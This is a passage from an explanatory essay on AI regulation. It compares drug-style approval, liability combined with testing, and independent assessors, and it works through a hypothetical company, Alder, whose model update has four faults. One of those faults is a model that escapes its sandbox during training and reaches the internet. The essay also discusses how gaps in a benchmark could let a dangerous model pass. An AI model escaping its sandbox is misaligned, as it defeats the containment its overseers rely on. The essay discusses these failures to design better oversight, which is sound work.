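Libnanews points out that the comparison with drugs is limited because people use a general model for very different tasks, and a developer can give it new tools after release. A drug company tests a pill for a particular illness, and the pill does not change after approval. An AI authority would have to say which uses and tools its approval covered, and review the approval when they changed.

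Drug control also involves more than a single decision before sale. In the United States, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days while the agency decides whether to object. The trials usually start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds and then thousands, and the FDA can halt them at any point. Drug development is therefore a staged release overseen by an outside authority, which weighs the benefits and risks of each drug instead of applying one fixed score to every drug.

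An AI authority that copied only the last step would have had no say over the July tests at OpenAI. If it copied the whole procedure, developers would need permission before starting a test that could harm outsiders. That would cost more and delay more research, so it would make sense only for a few dangerous experiments.

No such international authority exists, and the June executive order on AI ruled out using its review as a licence. An official who must approve each model may also hold back a useful one to avoid blame. A deadline like the FDA's 30 days can reduce the delay, since a trial may begin if the agency doesn't object in time. But an overloaded agency may then let a dangerous trial go ahead.

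### Testing combined with liability

Under a liability rule, Alder can release its model without permission, and anyone the model harms can sue. A court can examine internal records that the public never sees. But it usually acts after the harm is done, so the rule prevents harm only if Alder expects to pay damages and changes its behaviour in advance.

The economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modelled this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, how much harm a new algorithm will do to people outside the company is highly uncertain. They found that neither compulsory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to produce the best result for society. When testing was cheap, requiring tests and making developers liable for harm came close, even if a developer could not pay for all the damage.

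Alder's earlier dilemma roughly shows why the combination helps. Releasing now was worth 200 million dollars to Alder and 300 million to everyone, but it carried a 2 per cent chance of an attack causing 20 billion dollars in damage, of which Alder could pay only 2 billion. Suppose the 2 per cent is the chance of a hidden flaw that makes the attack certain, and a test costing 50 million dollars would reveal the flaw.

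| Rule | What happens | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Alder releases the model untested | $100 million loss |
| Approval, without the test | Officials refuse, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit | Nothing gained or lost |
| Compulsory testing alone | Alder tests the model and releases it whatever the result | $150 million loss |
| Liability alone | Alder releases the model untested | $100 million loss |
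| Testing and liability | Alder tests the model and releases it only if there is no flaw | $244 million gain |

With liability alone, Alder expects a profit of 160 million dollars if it skips the test and 146 million if it pays for the test, so it skips it. If the law requires testing but not compensation, Alder learns about the flaw but has no financial reason to act on it. When both rules apply and the test finds a flaw, releasing the model would gain Alder 200 million dollars but lead to a certain loss of 2 billion. Alder therefore holds the model back, even though it could never have paid the full 20 billion.

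An agency that ordered the test and blocked flawed models would do equally well in this example. But real developers also choose what kind of model to build, and if an agency can only accept or refuse a model, they can pick the most profitable design that will pass. Liability gives them a reason to make a design safer than it needs to be to pass.

The example makes liability look more effective than it is, because the test gives a perfect answer. Suppose a less conclusive test only raised the estimated chance of an attack from 2 to 8 per cent. Alder's expected loss would be 160 million dollars, still less than its gain, so it would release the model even though everyone's expected loss from an attack would be 1.6 billion dollars.

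Victims must also be able to show that a particular model harmed them. Hugging Face could do so because its investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. A hospital attacked by criminals might never learn which model the criminals used. If developers expect that, the threat of a lawsuit will not restrain them much.

### Who checks the test?

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's solution depends on a test that measures the right thing. If Alder chooses the test, runs it and announces the result, it has a reason to prefer an easy one. A government can make a similar mistake without meaning to deceive. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director has authority over both the secret standard for dangerous models and the decision about which models meet it.

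The Federation of American Scientists criticises this arrangement because it gives outsiders with the right expertise no chance to catch errors. Suppose the agency's benchmark includes only attacks on office computers. A model that is unusually good at attacking power stations might score below the threshold, and the agency would correctly report that the model was not covered. Staff who overlooked power stations when they wrote the benchmark are likely to overlook them again when they read the results. If they did notice the gap, they would have to admit their own mistake, which is harder than reporting someone else's.

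A separate assessor can judge whether the test makes sense as well as whether the model passed it. The British AI Security Institute did something like this when it tested GPT-6 Astra in its own simulation instead of relying on OpenAI's. Partly for the same reason, the Pentagon gave the power to advance major missile defence programmes to someone other than the director who ran them.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. One candidate is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers investigated the rising cost of Global Hawk. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and the terms of their government funding restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time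 and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

It also recommends that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that outsiders can tell whether officials had a good reason to leave out a hospital.

The proposal would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose who checks one of its own agencies. A research centre that relies on military contracts might hesitate to call a military benchmark worthless. Still, its staff would not have written the benchmark, and they could at least put their objections on record.

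### One update, four faults

Suppose Alder prepares an update that lets its model work on a customer's software overnight without supervision. The update turns out to have four faults. During training, the model gets out of its sandbox and reaches the internet. The finished model refuses only 940 of 1,000 requests for attack code, down from 970. A month after launch, Alder connects it to email, and criminals use it to send convincing fake bank emails. Finally, the model often writes password software with a subtle weakness that no expert yet knows about. Programmers copy the code into thousands of products, and by the time criminals exploit the weakness two years later, nobody can tell which code came from Alder.

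The table is based on three assumptions: the embedded evaluator has terms like METR's at Anthropic, the agreed plan requires at least 970 refusals and allows no new tools, and the approving agency examines the model only once, just before launch.

| Fault | Embedded evaluator | Safety case with outside review | Agreed change plan | Approval before release | Testing with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
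| Model escapes during training | Could notice and report it, but not stop the run | Only if Alder needs an accepted case before training | No | No, it comes too late | Only if Alder must test its sandbox first |
| Refusals fall to 940 | Yes, but Alder could launch anyway | Yes, if the reviewer can withhold acceptance | Yes, Alder must apply again | Yes, if the agency runs its own test | Only if Alder expects a launch to cost it more than a delay |
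| Email makes fraud easier | Possibly, if still working there | Only if Alder must revise the case | Yes, the tool is outside the plan | No | Possibly, if Alder must test new tools and victims can identify the model |
| Hidden weakness in passwords | No | No | No | No | No |

The fall in refusals is the easiest fault to catch, because Alder already measures it and every option gives somebody a chance to act on the result. The email tool is harder to catch, because Alder could sincerely believe that it had changed only a product feature, not the model. The change plan works well here because adding a tool is enough to trigger a review, without anyone first having to prove that the tool is dangerous.

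An evaluator who is already in the building is the most useful person for dealing with the escape, but in this version the evaluator can only warn Alder's managers and publish later. Alder could agree in advance to stop a run when the evaluator asks, or a regulator could employ the evaluator and order the stop itself. The evaluator could act without a written limit for every kind of escape, just as the commander at Edwards Air Force Base halted Global Hawk's flights without needing a requirement for it first.

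None of the options catches the weak password software, because nobody knows what to test for and the harm appears too late and too indirectly for a lawsuit. Once somebody discovers the weakness, Alder can correct its hosted model within a day, but the copied code will remain in the other companies' products until each company finds and repairs it.
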